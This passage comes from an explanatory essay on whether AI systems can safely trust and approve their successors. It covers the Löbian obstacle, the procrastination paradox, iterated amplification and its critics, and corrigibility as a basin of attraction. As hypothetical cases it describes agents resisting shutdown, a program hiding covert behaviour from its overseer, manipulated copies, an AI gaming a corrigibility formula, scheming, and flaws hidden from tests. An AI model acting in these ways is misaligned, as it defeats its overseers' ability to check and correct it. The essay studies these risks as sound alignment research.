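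That successor can approve one with *T*₅, and the seventh rewrite produces an agent with *T*₀, which can't use this argument to approve anything further. Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ only lengthens the chain. An agent could even begin with all of the systems combined and so approve a successor with any number. But it would have to pick a particular number when it built that successor, and the number would fall by one with each later rewrite.

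AI designers intend each generation to be more capable than the last, but here each generation has weaker grounds than the last for trusting its successors. The problem also affects agents that don't want to change. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code alone as one more choice of successor, because the unchanged agent will make the next decision. An agent with a strict safety requirement might then be unable to prove that its future self is safe. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes on the problems left open after a MIRI workshop, most logical agents of this kind would want to destroy themselves for that reason.

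### The button nobody presses

Agents can also fail by trusting their successors too freely. Fallenstein and Soares describe the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each moment the agent can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation a moment later. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone now, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button still gets pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it may do nothing now. Since every later moment is identical, it does nothing forever.

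The agents' reasoning has an inductive step but no base case, as a reader who commented on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* noted. Let *P*ₖ be the statement that someone presses the button at moment *k* or later. *P*ₖ₊₁ implies *P*ₖ, because "from moment 8 on" is included in "from moment 7 on". Each agent relies on an implication of this kind, and every one of them is correct. But they all also hold if nobody ever presses the button and every *P*ₖ is false. In the arguments of the earlier sections, the base case is the first system. Here each agent's claim depends on a later agent, so the base case would have to be some later agent that presses the button without relying on anyone else.

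A deadline would give an agent a reason to press the button. If a press only counts within the first 100 moments, the agent at the last of those moments can't leave it to a successor. An agent that valued an early press more than a late one would also have a reason to press at once.

The paradox requires agents that can prove their successors trustworthy, which Löb's theorem rules out for agents that all use one consistent system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this with an endless sequence of different systems, each of which proves that everything provable in the next is true. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013), points out that these systems are consistent but prove some false statements. This is possible because a later agent might always press the button, so no observation can refute "someone will press the button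 eventually". According to the workshop notes, agents built on this sequence do procrastinate forever.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory presses the button because it can't prove that its successor would press it. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects such an agent from the paradox, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The button story needs only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, so it depends much less on formal logic than the obstacle does. Fallenstein had already found nearly the same failure in a system by Christiano and others that used probabilities instead of proofs. People can fail this way too. A company could sensibly leave a hard safety problem to next year's AI system because that system will be better at solving it, then make the same decision every year and never solve the problem.

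### Repairs and what they cost

Fallenstein's 2013 note, which describes joint work with Christiano, contains an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements. System *n* consists of ordinary arithmetic and the axiom that if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then system *n* + 1 is consistent. Arithmetic can check whether any particular number encodes such a proof, so system 7 can prove that 7 does not, and therefore that system 8 is consistent. The sequence avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because ordinary arithmetic can't prove the general statement that no number encodes such a proof.

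Consistency is weaker than full reliability, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose system 8 is consistent and proves that an AI will never destroy the world. If the AI did destroy the world, a finite calculation could confirm it, at least in a world that a computer could simulate. System 8 could carry out that calculation and so also prove that the AI destroys the world, which would be a contradiction. Since system 8 is consistent, its original proof must be correct.

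The same argument fails for the button, because no finite calculation can confirm that nobody ever presses it. The repair therefore works for goals of the form "this never happens" but not for goals of the form "this happens eventually". This limits its use for safety less than it may seem, because "never resists a shutdown order" has the right form, provided a computer could check at each moment whether the agent was resisting. Fallenstein and Soares also extended the method to agents that maximise total reward over time, as long as rewards in the distant future count for very little.

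An agent in this chain still can't trust an exact copy of itself, because each successor needs the next system in the sequence. It would have to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code. Another repair, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust its unchanged future self and avoids the button problem, but only for some of its goals. According to the workshop notes, such an agent trusts a copy's future decisions but not the decision it faces right now.

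Two examples in the notes show how much ordinary trust is still missing. In the first, an agent proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it once had a proof, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true. In the second, an agent facing a hard decision sees an identical copy in the same situation do the calculation and choose an action. Copying that action would save time, but the agent can't justify doing so.

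A commenter on the notes doubted that an agent should accept this kind of evidence. If it did, someone could tell the agent that it was about to take a certain action. The agent would infer that the action was safe, because it takes only safe actions, and would then take it, whatever it was. The commenter proposed requiring that some particular version of the agent had actually checked the action. The author accepted the point and restricted the example to a copy that had decided for itself. If an AI overseer approves a model partly because an earlier overseer approved it, the same question arises of whether any overseer actually checked the model.

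### Trust without proof

Later work drops the requirement of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. They look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected value would leave its own future choices alone.

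The easiest case is an agent that chooses one complete plan for every situation it could meet. If its rewards depend only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, it gains nothing by rewriting itself, because its original plan could have included the same actions. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so there is no later agent for it to trust.

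A more realistic agent decides each situation as it comes, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing for choosing one of each. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too. It may then end up with $5 when it could have had $10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

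Their main theorem assumes that such problems don't arise. It also assumes that a rewrite changes only one future choice and never triggers further rewrites, which excludes the long chains of rewrites that matter most for AI. Its strongest assumption is that, before the agent knows what it will choose later, it values that choice at least as highly as the best option it could have picked out in advance. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. They present all their results as sketches.

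A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the foresight assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by some small amount, a rewrite can look better than no rewrite by at most that amount. In the previous section's terms, the error adds rather than multiplies. The follow-up does not show that the agent will choose not to rewrite itself.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the AI systems that companies build. Neural networks do not choose their actions by looking for proofs in set theory. Fallenstein and Soares concede that their agents are unrealistic, but they expect a self-improving system to use formal logic when it needs very high confidence in a successor's code, and they expect similar problems to appear in other frameworks. In comments published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher wrote that the systems in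 question need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do.

Such limits on proof may seldom matter in practice, however, because computer scientists routinely prove useful facts about particular programs even though no method works for every program. An AI system that judges its successor by testing it, as developers do now, avoids the Löbian obstacle but faces the statistical problems described in the previous section. The button paradox seems more likely than the Löbian obstacle to matter for real systems, because careless delegation is enough to cause it.

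Even a fully successful theorem about self-trust, like the guarantees for imitation learning, would not show whether the first agent's goal was good.

### When the judge changes along the way

The agents in these proofs keep the same goal throughout, but Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes one whose values change. Gandhi would refuse any sum to take a pill that made him a murderer, but someone offers him a million dollars for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity, and then he gets the same offer again.

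After careful thought, the original Gandhi might decide that five pills are safe and six are too many. But after five pills he has only 95% of his original reluctance, so the Gandhi who decides whether to take a sixth cares a little less about non-violence than the one who set the limit. If each Gandhi is comfortable with losing another five points, the 95% Gandhi will go down to 90%, the 90% Gandhi to 85%, and after twenty rounds he will have no reluctance left.

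In the similar example of a developer who compares each model with the one before it, an outsider with a fixed standard could look at the fortieth model and see how far it had fallen. Gandhi's standard, however, falls along with his behaviour, so the final Gandhi has no regrets, and asking him whether the process went well would reveal nothing. If AI systems approve their successors and their values shift slightly each time, the last system's satisfaction with the result is equally poor evidence that the process went well.

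If Gandhi foresees that he would take all hundred pills, he should refuse the first. Alexander thinks that refusing gives up almost free money, and suggests that Gandhi instead bind himself in advance to stop at five. He could swear an oath or, if he didn't trust himself to keep it, give his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth pill. The friend has taken no pills, so the limit no longer depends on the values that the pills change.

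A limit is easier to keep if it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people settle on an obvious option, now called a Schelling point, when nothing else distinguishes the choices. In Alexander's example, he is playing a computer game and means to stop after ten more minutes. At midnight, playing until 12:10 looks better than stopping, and at 12:10, playing until 12:20 looks better too. If he commits early in the evening to stopping at midnight, he can treat the choice at midnight as one between stopping and probably playing all night. A limit of 11:50 would be weaker, because midnight would look like a good replacement.

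### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a related case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), in which nobody's values need to change. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial has settings from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Before deciding each week, he may briefly try other settings. Each increase seems worth taking, since he gets the money and notices no extra pain. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

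The man's preferences are circular, since he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn accepted that a reasonable person could have such preferences. He argued that the man should compare a few widely spaced settings, where he can feel the differences, choose a stopping point that gives a good balance of money and pain, and keep to it. One more increase will still look attractive when he gets there, but Quinn held that he should stop anyway because he made the plan with good reason and has learned nothing new since.

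Several philosophers have replied that the puzzle misdescribes the man's situation. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) argued that some increases must make a difference even if he can't detect it by comparing neighbouring settings directly. If he rated his pain many times at each setting, the average rating would have to rise somewhere between 0 and 1,000. He should then use standard decision theory to weigh that expected increase against the money and decide where to stop. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) argued that he is using a rule of thumb, ignoring the pain when two options are almost equally painful and looking only at the money. The rule usually works, but a rational person who saw where it led here would revise his preferences.

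Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) defended a view closer to Quinn's. The man wants a life without serious pain, and this aim is vague in the way "heap" is vague in the sorites paradox. No single increase defeats it, so no particular increase is forbidden, but he fails if he never stops. He can therefore rationally stop at any of a range of settings, even though he can't show that the one he picked is better than the next.

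The disagreement affects how a developer should set a limit on a chain of AI systems. If Arntzenius and McCarthy's reply carries over, enough careful measurement would locate the steps that do too much harm, and the limit could go just before them. If Tenenbaum and Raffman's does, there may be no such place, and the developer would have to choose a somewhat arbitrary limit and keep to it even when someone correctly pointed out that one more step would make no difference. Given Gandhi's case, the developer should also choose the limit before the chain starts, and give the power to enforce it to people whose judgement the chain does not change.

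## Iterated amplification as an argument by induction

The idealised agents of the previous section had to approve a successor on their own. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano developed in a series of essays from about 2016, a person and many copies of a trusted model instead work together to train the next model. This team is more capable than any single copy, so the overseer does not have to be weaker than the model it oversees, unlike in most plans for a chain of AI systems.

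### How the cycle works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem of where a training signal comes from. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can demonstrate the best transit system for a city or tell at a glance whether a proposed design is good. However, people can often split such a task into parts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. They could also do the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

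Each round of the method has two halves:

- Amplification: a person takes a hard question, splits it into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. This team is slow and expensive, but its answers are better than a single copy's.
- Distillation: a new model trains to give the team's answers directly, without the splitting. It is fast and nearly as good as the team.

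The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

A miniature version of a task from the 2018 experiments shows how ability builds up. A counter moves around five squares, from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The task is to find where a counter that starts on square 1 will be after four moves. Suppose the person can only look up single moves and combine two answers. In the first round, the person answers two-move questions with two look-ups, and the model learns to answer them directly. In the second round, the person asks one copy of the model where the counter is two moves after square 1 (square 5), asks another copy where it is two moves after square 5 (square 4), and answers "square 4". The next model learns to answer four-move questions directly. After six rounds, the model can answer 64-move questions, although the person never combined more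 than two answers.

Comparing two transit designs works in much the same way. Subquestions about usefulness, cost and risk split further into questions about routes, delays and interest rates. But here the person also has to decide how much extra money a shorter wait is worth. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn these value judgements along with the skills.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, learned by a similar cycle. It searched through many lines of play, trained its network to predict the move that the search would choose, and then searched again with the improved network. The rules of Go determine who won, so a bad habit eventually leads to losses. Iterated amplification has no such outside standard. It treats whatever the person's way of splitting and combining questions produces as a good answer, so there is no final score to show when that method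 goes wrong.

The chain can be short. If the person always has two copies of the latest model to help and the starting model is useless, the first trained model imitates one person, the second imitates a team of three, and the third a team of seven. The tenth imitates 1,023 people and the twentieth about a million.

### What each half-step has to preserve

The base case is that the first model is as trustworthy as the person it imitates. The step condition has two parts, one for each half of the cycle. A team of trustworthy copies must be trustworthy, and the model that learns from the team must not acquire aims the team lacked or lose anything the team cared about. For the method to reach high ability, people must also be able to keep improving their answers by delegating.

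Christiano wants to pass corrigibility along from each model to the next. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), the researcher Wei Dai described corrigibility as trying to help the user and keep the user in control. Christiano does not require the early models to understand human values, since a later, more capable model could learn what the user values. Dai thought corrigibility might survive small errors better than a direct attempt to learn values would, but warned that this advantage could be illusory.

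Amplification makes errors more frequent unless something counteracts it. A person who relies on ten answers, each with a 1% chance of being disastrous, gets a disastrous result almost 10% of the time. Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, in which three copies of the agent each propose an action, discuss the proposals and vote, so that two sound copies can overrule one that has gone wrong.

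Whether this is enough depends on how fast the errors grow. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time and amplification multiplies that by ten, to 1%. A vote, as with the three independent checkers described earlier, reduces this to 0.03%, which is below the starting rate, and the next round can begin from there. If amplification instead multiplies the rate by a hundred, to 10%, the vote reduces it only to 2.8%, and the chain gets worse with every round. For a multiplier *k*, the failure rate after the vote ends up lower than it started only if the starting rate is below about 1/(3*k*²).

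Christiano pointed out that voting is also harder for agents than for von Neumann's circuits, because a question can have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, three copies may well propose three different answers. Unless they can recognise each other's proposals as good, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need similar abilities, since a rogue copy much cleverer than the others could persuade them to agree with it.

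In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Many copies of him would be very unlikely to feel it on the same day. But some situations, such as reading a message written to manipulate them, might set off every copy at once. Voting then does harm, as it did in von Neumann's machines when most lines were wrong. His answer, security amplification, is to show each copy so little information that testers could search in advance for anything that might corrupt it.

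When the team distils by grading the new model's work instead of demonstrating how to do it, the overseer may reward the wrong behaviour even if it is smarter than the system it oversees. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes this problem, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). A model writes a program that solves Rubik's cubes and also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. The overseer can easily check that the program solves the cubes, but not that it does nothing else. Christiano proposes letting the overseer see the model's reasoning, perhaps by training an explanation-writing system that shares part of the model's network. He would also search for situations in which the model behaves badly and use methods for proving that it won't.

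### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that almost any system is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, serves its users well as long as it can't influence which messages people send. It is easy to require that the next system behave well on the old tasks with the old powers. But iterated amplification requires it to behave well on new tasks with new powers, and good behaviour on the old ones does not establish that.

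Armstrong and Christiano discussed this again in September 2018. On a simple reading of iterated amplification, each system is "nice" and can therefore check that its successor is nice too. Armstrong objected that a system may be nice only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain actions, so its niceness doesn't show that a successor without those limits will be nice.

Christiano confirmed that his definition of alignment also includes judging successors well. Armstrong accepted that this broader property passes down the chain, but found it much less intuitive, because the people who start the chain must rely on every later system's judgement.

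He expected any proposed definition of alignment to end in one of four ways:

- It does not pass from one system to the next.
- It passes, but only because it already contains everything that makes an AI safe at any level of power, so the induction does no work.
- It passes and the induction does some work, but the property is too narrow to make the final system safe.
- It passes and the final system is safe, but only one or two rounds were needed.

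Armstrong thought the last outcome was the least likely. When a reader asked what it would look like, he described a design that would be safe once a few specific problems were solved, with a few levels of smarter, tightly constrained systems solving them. That would be a much more modest use of the method than Christiano had in mind.

The reader answered that the list seemed right for systems that each maximise some simple goal, but the early systems need not do that. A system could be uncertain about how best to help people, and so ask them questions and defer to them. It might go through many rounds this way before it learned enough to act on its own view of what is good. If so, the rounds would matter and the first system would not need to contain the answer. The dispute then becomes whether deference can survive many rounds, which Armstrong's list can't settle, since he offered it as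 an intuition.

Another reader objected that even if each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, it will probably be lost eventually, and that smaller steps mean more rounds. The number of rounds may be less of a problem for iterated amplification, because the imitated team at least doubles in size each round. Twenty rounds at 99.9% have a 98% chance of all succeeding. Achieving 99.9% in each round is harder than keeping the number of rounds small, because the team in a late round relies on an enormous number of earlier judgements.

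Another comment gave an example of a flaw that would not show up in early rounds. An AI gives no weight to how much energy it uses, and each version uses ten times as much as the last, starting from one watt. After ten rounds it uses ten gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large power stations, and nine rounds later it uses a billion times more. If the systems don't check energy use, each one could correctly approve the next by its own standard.

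### Extreme situations and hidden errors

In *Prize for probable problems* (March 2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and listed several possible dealbreakers. Some important parts of human thought might be too large to learn safely from a person in one piece, yet impossible to split. Corrigibility might be incoherent or hard to learn, or amplification might destroy it. Amplification might also magnify certain errors that would be hard to control.

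The largest award, $5,000, went to Dai for the post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. Dai saw a dilemma in security amplification. If the model learns from people who see large amounts of information at once, a manipulative input could corrupt them, and the model would learn the corrupted version. If it learns from people who see only small pieces, they may never use much of what they know about being helpful. That knowledge may be like a translator's sense of how words fit together, which is half-conscious and built up over a lifetime.

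Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing, from computer security, that limiting what each copy sees may protect the copies, but the whole system could still behave like a general-purpose computer and run whatever program an attacker hid in its input. Attackers already do this to ordinary software by stringing together individually harmless pieces of existing code. William Saunders added that copies which each see only a fragment may also be worse at noticing an attack, so the system could become less secure overall even if each copy is safer.

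One reader objected that alignment depends mainly on what a system does in extreme situations, because a very powerful AI is itself an extreme situation. The reader argued that the early systems never meet such situations, so even the first round can't show that alignment carries over to them. Christiano agreed that a model would fall back on ordinary habits in unusual circumstances, but he needed it only to remain corrigible there. This requires that corrigibility makes sense and is easy enough to learn, and that training can prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar conditions. He thought the first requirement was probably met, though far from certain, and was less confident of the second.

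A related comment was that each system must recognise when a question is too far from its training for its answer to be reliable, but developers can't train it to recognise the questions that systems will face ten rounds later, because those questions don't exist yet. Christiano accepted that the scheme needs a guarantee about situations nobody can sample. He said that wrong guesses about what people want are tolerable if the system treats them as provisional and does nothing irreversible, and he hoped that a smarter overseer could recognise the rare, serious kind of mistake. Even so, he wrote that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

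Luca Rade made the most detailed case that errors would build up. He assumed, in Christiano's favour, an honest person in charge, reliable voting and a solution to informed oversight. He argued that voting removes only errors that a sound copy would recognise. An error that no copy can recognise will be present in all of them, and the next team may contain thousands of copies, each expressing it differently. The new model then learns from all these variations at once.

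Rade thought such errors were likely because the model never sees everything behind a person's decisions. Suppose an overseer rejects a long plan because she remembers that the client disliked a similar one. The model sees the plan and the rejection, but not the memory, and may conclude that the plan was too long. If it does, every copy will tend to avoid long plans, and voting among them can't recover the real reason. In the same way, Rade argued, a model would learn how corrigible people behave without learning what corrigibility is. Voting would keep each model close to the one before it, but the chain could still drift far from the original in small steps.

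Christiano regards missing information of this sort as a general problem of machine learning, not a special weakness of his method. Rade replied that some ways of learning avoid it, such as gradually coming to understand another person by asking questions. The person who takes part in every round also limits the drift somewhat, because she still has her memories and might notice that the copies have become oddly averse to long plans. But as the models improve, she spends more of her time coordinating answers that she can't check, so she has fewer chances to notice. The outcome depends on how quickly this happens, which neither side measured.

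### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Yudkowsky criticized amplification itself. He started from the point, which he expected Christiano to accept, that a system can have aligned parts without being aligned as a whole. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside his room take him for a fluent speaker. Searle used the story to argue that a computer running such rules would not understand Chinese. Yudkowsky instead argued that the room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the man inside can't use it to order the meal he wants, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, if thousands of kind people each carried out one small operation of a computer, their kindness would not affect the program it ran.

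Yudkowsky thought that amplification might produce a misaligned system even if the people in it had good intentions. In the version he had discussed with Christiano, each simulated person works for a single day and passes messages to others, and nobody sees all of the work. He asked how such a group, whose members could learn basic algebra in a day but no more, would invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they managed it by running a larger process that none of them understood, their good intentions would not guide it.

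Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts guarantee an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes from specific pressures, such as a search that rewards whatever output looks best to an evaluator. He wanted to build weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that add ability but no new pressures, and repeat. One reader objected that the pressures obviously exist, since even people who work for one another have conflicting interests. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove them and didn't claim to have done so. He named several sources of pressure that still worried him, including harmful ideas that might spread through the group because they are good at spreading.

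Much of this dispute is about how finely people can divide intellectual work. In the discussion that followed, one reader found it plausible that many scientists working for a week each could together match any human research, but doubted that any number of scientists with ten minutes each could do so, unless they became "human transistors" in a machine they did not understand. Longer working periods would ease Yudkowsky's worry, but they make training examples much more expensive and expose each copy to more material that might corrupt it. Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky should look for simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test them.

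Yudkowsky's other main objection was to distillation. He found the method exciting because a perfect imitation of a good person would be exactly as good as that person. But he argued that imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. People are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system able to imitate a person perfectly would probably be superhuman already, and developers would need to trust it before the chain began. If the imitation is imperfect, its safety depends on the kind of imperfection. A slightly less intelligent copy of Christiano would probably be safe, but a copy that merely seemed human to other humans could have almost any hidden flaw.

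Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that he didn't rely on it. His imitations could "mess up all over the place" as long as they did nothing harmful on purpose. To prevent deliberate harm, he relied on informed oversight and on training that prevents the worst failures. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible. So by the end of the exchange, the safety of each round depended on solving two open problems rather than on the resemblance between one system and the next.

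### The idea since 2018

The 2018 experiments used toy problems and a short program in place of the person, so they could not settle these disputes. Christiano's later work moved towards the problems he had named. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't find it out. They considered giving the people AI assistants, as amplification does, but feared that a model could learn things in training so fast that no process of human-style inquiry could keep up. The model could then know something that would change the verdict of the people and their assistants, without their ever learning it.

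Christiano has also distinguished supervision that fails because the evaluations are too poor from supervision that fails because the model is scheming. AI assistants for the overseer address poor evaluations but do much less about scheming.

Few people defend the full cycle as a complete plan, but parts of it are widely used. Developers routinely let a model work on a problem at length and then train it, or a smaller model, to reach the same answers more directly. In mathematics and programming they can usually check those answers, so this resembles AlphaGo Zero more than Christiano's proposal. The chain that Clymer described in 2025, in which many weaker agents together judge a stronger one, is closer to Christiano's idea, as are the methods that Google DeepMind's researchers call "amplified oversight".

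The best-known related method is debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, after which a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Like amplification, debate breaks a hard question into parts that a person can judge. But the debaters choose which parts to examine, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

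The voting system that solved the million-move puzzle described earlier is a successor to reliability amplification. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a set of notes from 2026, generalises the result to weak checks, as long as they approve right answers more often than wrong ones and their errors are sufficiently independent. For example, if each check is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent checks is right about 98% of the time. According to the notes, the main obstacle when language models do the checking is making their errors independent. Rade's hidden errors are an extreme case of errors that are not independent.

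Recent work on debate also requires less than the original induction. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would need to show before using an AI system for safety research inside a company. The system must have learned to debate well, good debating must make it mostly honest, and continued training must keep it honest while it is in use. The setting must also tolerate some errors, so the argument covers one system in one role, and the developer would have to make it again for that system's successor.

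Christiano had limited his claim in a similar way in the *Prize for probable problems* discussion. He hoped his method would work at any scale for one type of AI design, but expected later designs to bring new alignment problems. An aligned AI would try to solve these problems but might fail.

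## Whether a nearly aligned system would correct its own flaws

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that a nearly corrigible system will want people to make it more corrigible, and will want the same for any system it builds. This argument is the basis for his hope that corrigibility would survive the small errors of iterated amplification. If he is right, flaws should shrink from one generation to the next, so *L* in the earlier equation for drift would be below 1, and the first system would only have to be roughly right. He described such systems as lying in a basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which a process moves towards the same end state, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom.

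### Why deviations might shrink

Most agents would prefer a successor that shares their own preferences. Suppose developers want an AI to care about people's health and happiness, but training leaves it caring slightly too much about happiness. If it designs its successor by its own standards, it will build in the same imbalance. A corrigible AI would instead try to give the successor its overseer's preferences. It may understand those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want that understanding improved.

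Christiano had in mind an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. When the overseer presses the off button, it turns off simply because the overseer wants it off. He expected this to be fairly easy to learn, because an AI doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to predict that people object to being lied to, and more capable systems should predict it better. He was less hopeful about an AI that accepts correction only because it serves long-term goals the AI shares with the overseer. If its version of those goals were even slightly off, it would have a reason to resist correction.

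He compared a chain of corrigible systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side leads back down, rather than along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. He acknowledged that this was a simplification, and that corrigibility learned in training gives no protection if the learning fails in unfamiliar conditions.

The argument assumes that a system's flaws don't stop it from seeking correction. An AI that overrates happiness may still ask people to check its priorities, but one that ignores people's corrections won't. Even if the system does seek correction, somebody has to find each flaw, and the repair has to remove more error than it adds. If people and AI together find 60% of the remaining deviation in each generation and repair half of what they find, *L* is 0.7. If they find only 2%, *L* is 0.99, which is too close to 1 to help much.

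### Corrigibility as the only goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Harms calls these people the principal, economists' term for someone on whose behalf an agent acts. An AI that also had the goal of making paperclips would have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. If its only goal is to empower the principal, it doesn't have that reason.

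In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a Doom Debates podcast discussion with former MIRI researcher Jeremy Gillen, Harms explained why he expects near misses at corrigibility to be recoverable. He imagined a "Sleepy Bot" that wants only to switch itself off. If training slightly missed this target, the AI might want never to be switched on again, and take over the world to make sure. An AI that had learned most human values but not all of them might fill the future with only the things it valued. A nearly corrigible AI, however, might notice that a certain kind of message would turn it against people, and report this to its developers as a flaw to fix. Harms said that a bad enough miss would still kill everyone.

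He also expects corrigibility to pass from one system to the next. An AI that wants to keep its principal in control has a reason to make its successor corrigible, because a successor that ignored the principal would take that control away. An earlier MIRI proposal, called utility indifference, lacks this property. It balanced an AI's ordinary goal against a goal of being shut down, so that the AI would not care which one it achieved, but such an AI has no reason to build the same balance into its successor.

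Turning this goal into mathematics has proved difficult. Harms's own formula rewarded an AI for serving a person's values in a hypothetical case where the person acted on values drawn at random. It then subtracted how well things would go, by the same random values, if the person acted on their real ones. He later realised that an AI could raise its score by making things go terribly in the second case, which is the one that would actually happen. He withdrew the formula. As far as he knows, none of the researchers who had read it noticed the problem.

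### A ship tested on a lake

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Gillen agrees that corrigibility is a good target but objects to the plan of reaching it by repeatedly finding and fixing flaws. He argues that once developers have fixed the flaws that tests reveal, they have nothing left to work on, even though flaws that appear only under later conditions remain.

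He gives the example of a shipbuilder who must deliver a cargo ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but who can test it only on a lake. Nobody has built a ship like it before. Lake tests are cheap, so the builder soon finds and fixes leaks, drag and poor handling under some loads. The hard part is working out how the ocean differs from the lake. No lake test strains the whole ship as a storm would, so the builder has to estimate the largest stresses that waves can cause, calculate how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately. The builder must make similar estimates for salt, sea life, minor collisions and human error. A builder who only made changes until the problems on the lake went away, without understanding them, would have almost no chance of delivering a ship that survives the storm.

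Developers test an AI while it has little power, has learned little since its training and has not thought about how to improve itself. All of this changes gradually as they use it for research. In Gillen's analogy, the storm corresponds to an AI that has helped run ten large research projects. By then it has designed improvements to itself, which engineers approved, and has learned to avoid its common mistakes. It has also thought hard about why it acts as it does and how its situation could be better.

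He uses human psychology to illustrate the kinds of flaw that could pass every early test. A person may have an ambition that they never think about until it comes within reach. They may behave well out of habits that satisfied their parents and teachers, and drop some of those habits after examining them. Or they may behave well by imagining what a mentor would say. If they consult the imagined mentor only when the mentor would know more than they do, they will stop once they know as much as the mentor. If they imagine the mentor in great detail, they also learn what the mentor would fail to notice.

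A corrigible AI would be willing to report such flaws, but it may not know about them. Gillen thinks it would mostly have to guess how future conditions will change it, as its developers do. The developers' usual and easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to add examples of it to the training data and train against them. This may hide evidence of the flaw, because the behaviour goes away but nobody can tell whether its cause has gone too.

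In the drift equation, *L* could be well below 1 for visible flaws but not for hidden ones. Suppose a system starts with a deviation of 0.10, of which tests can reveal 0.08. Each generation halves the visible part and adds 0.005 to the hidden part. The total falls to 0.045 within three generations, then climbs back to 0.10 by the sixteenth. By then the visible part is almost zero, so the system would look nearly perfect in the developers' tests.

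In the comments on his post, Gillen applied the argument to the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop. In that ending, a company trains a model called Safer-1 that reasons in readable English, and researchers read its reasoning to find out which training methods give it the right goals. They use those methods to train Safer-2, which then oversees Safer-3, a smarter model whose reasoning people can't follow. Gillen objects that the researchers have picked the methods that produce reasoning that looks corrigible. If Safer-2 only looks corrigible, the plan fails just as people start relying on Safer-2 to oversee a model they can't check themselves.

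### Going slowly and reading the reasoning

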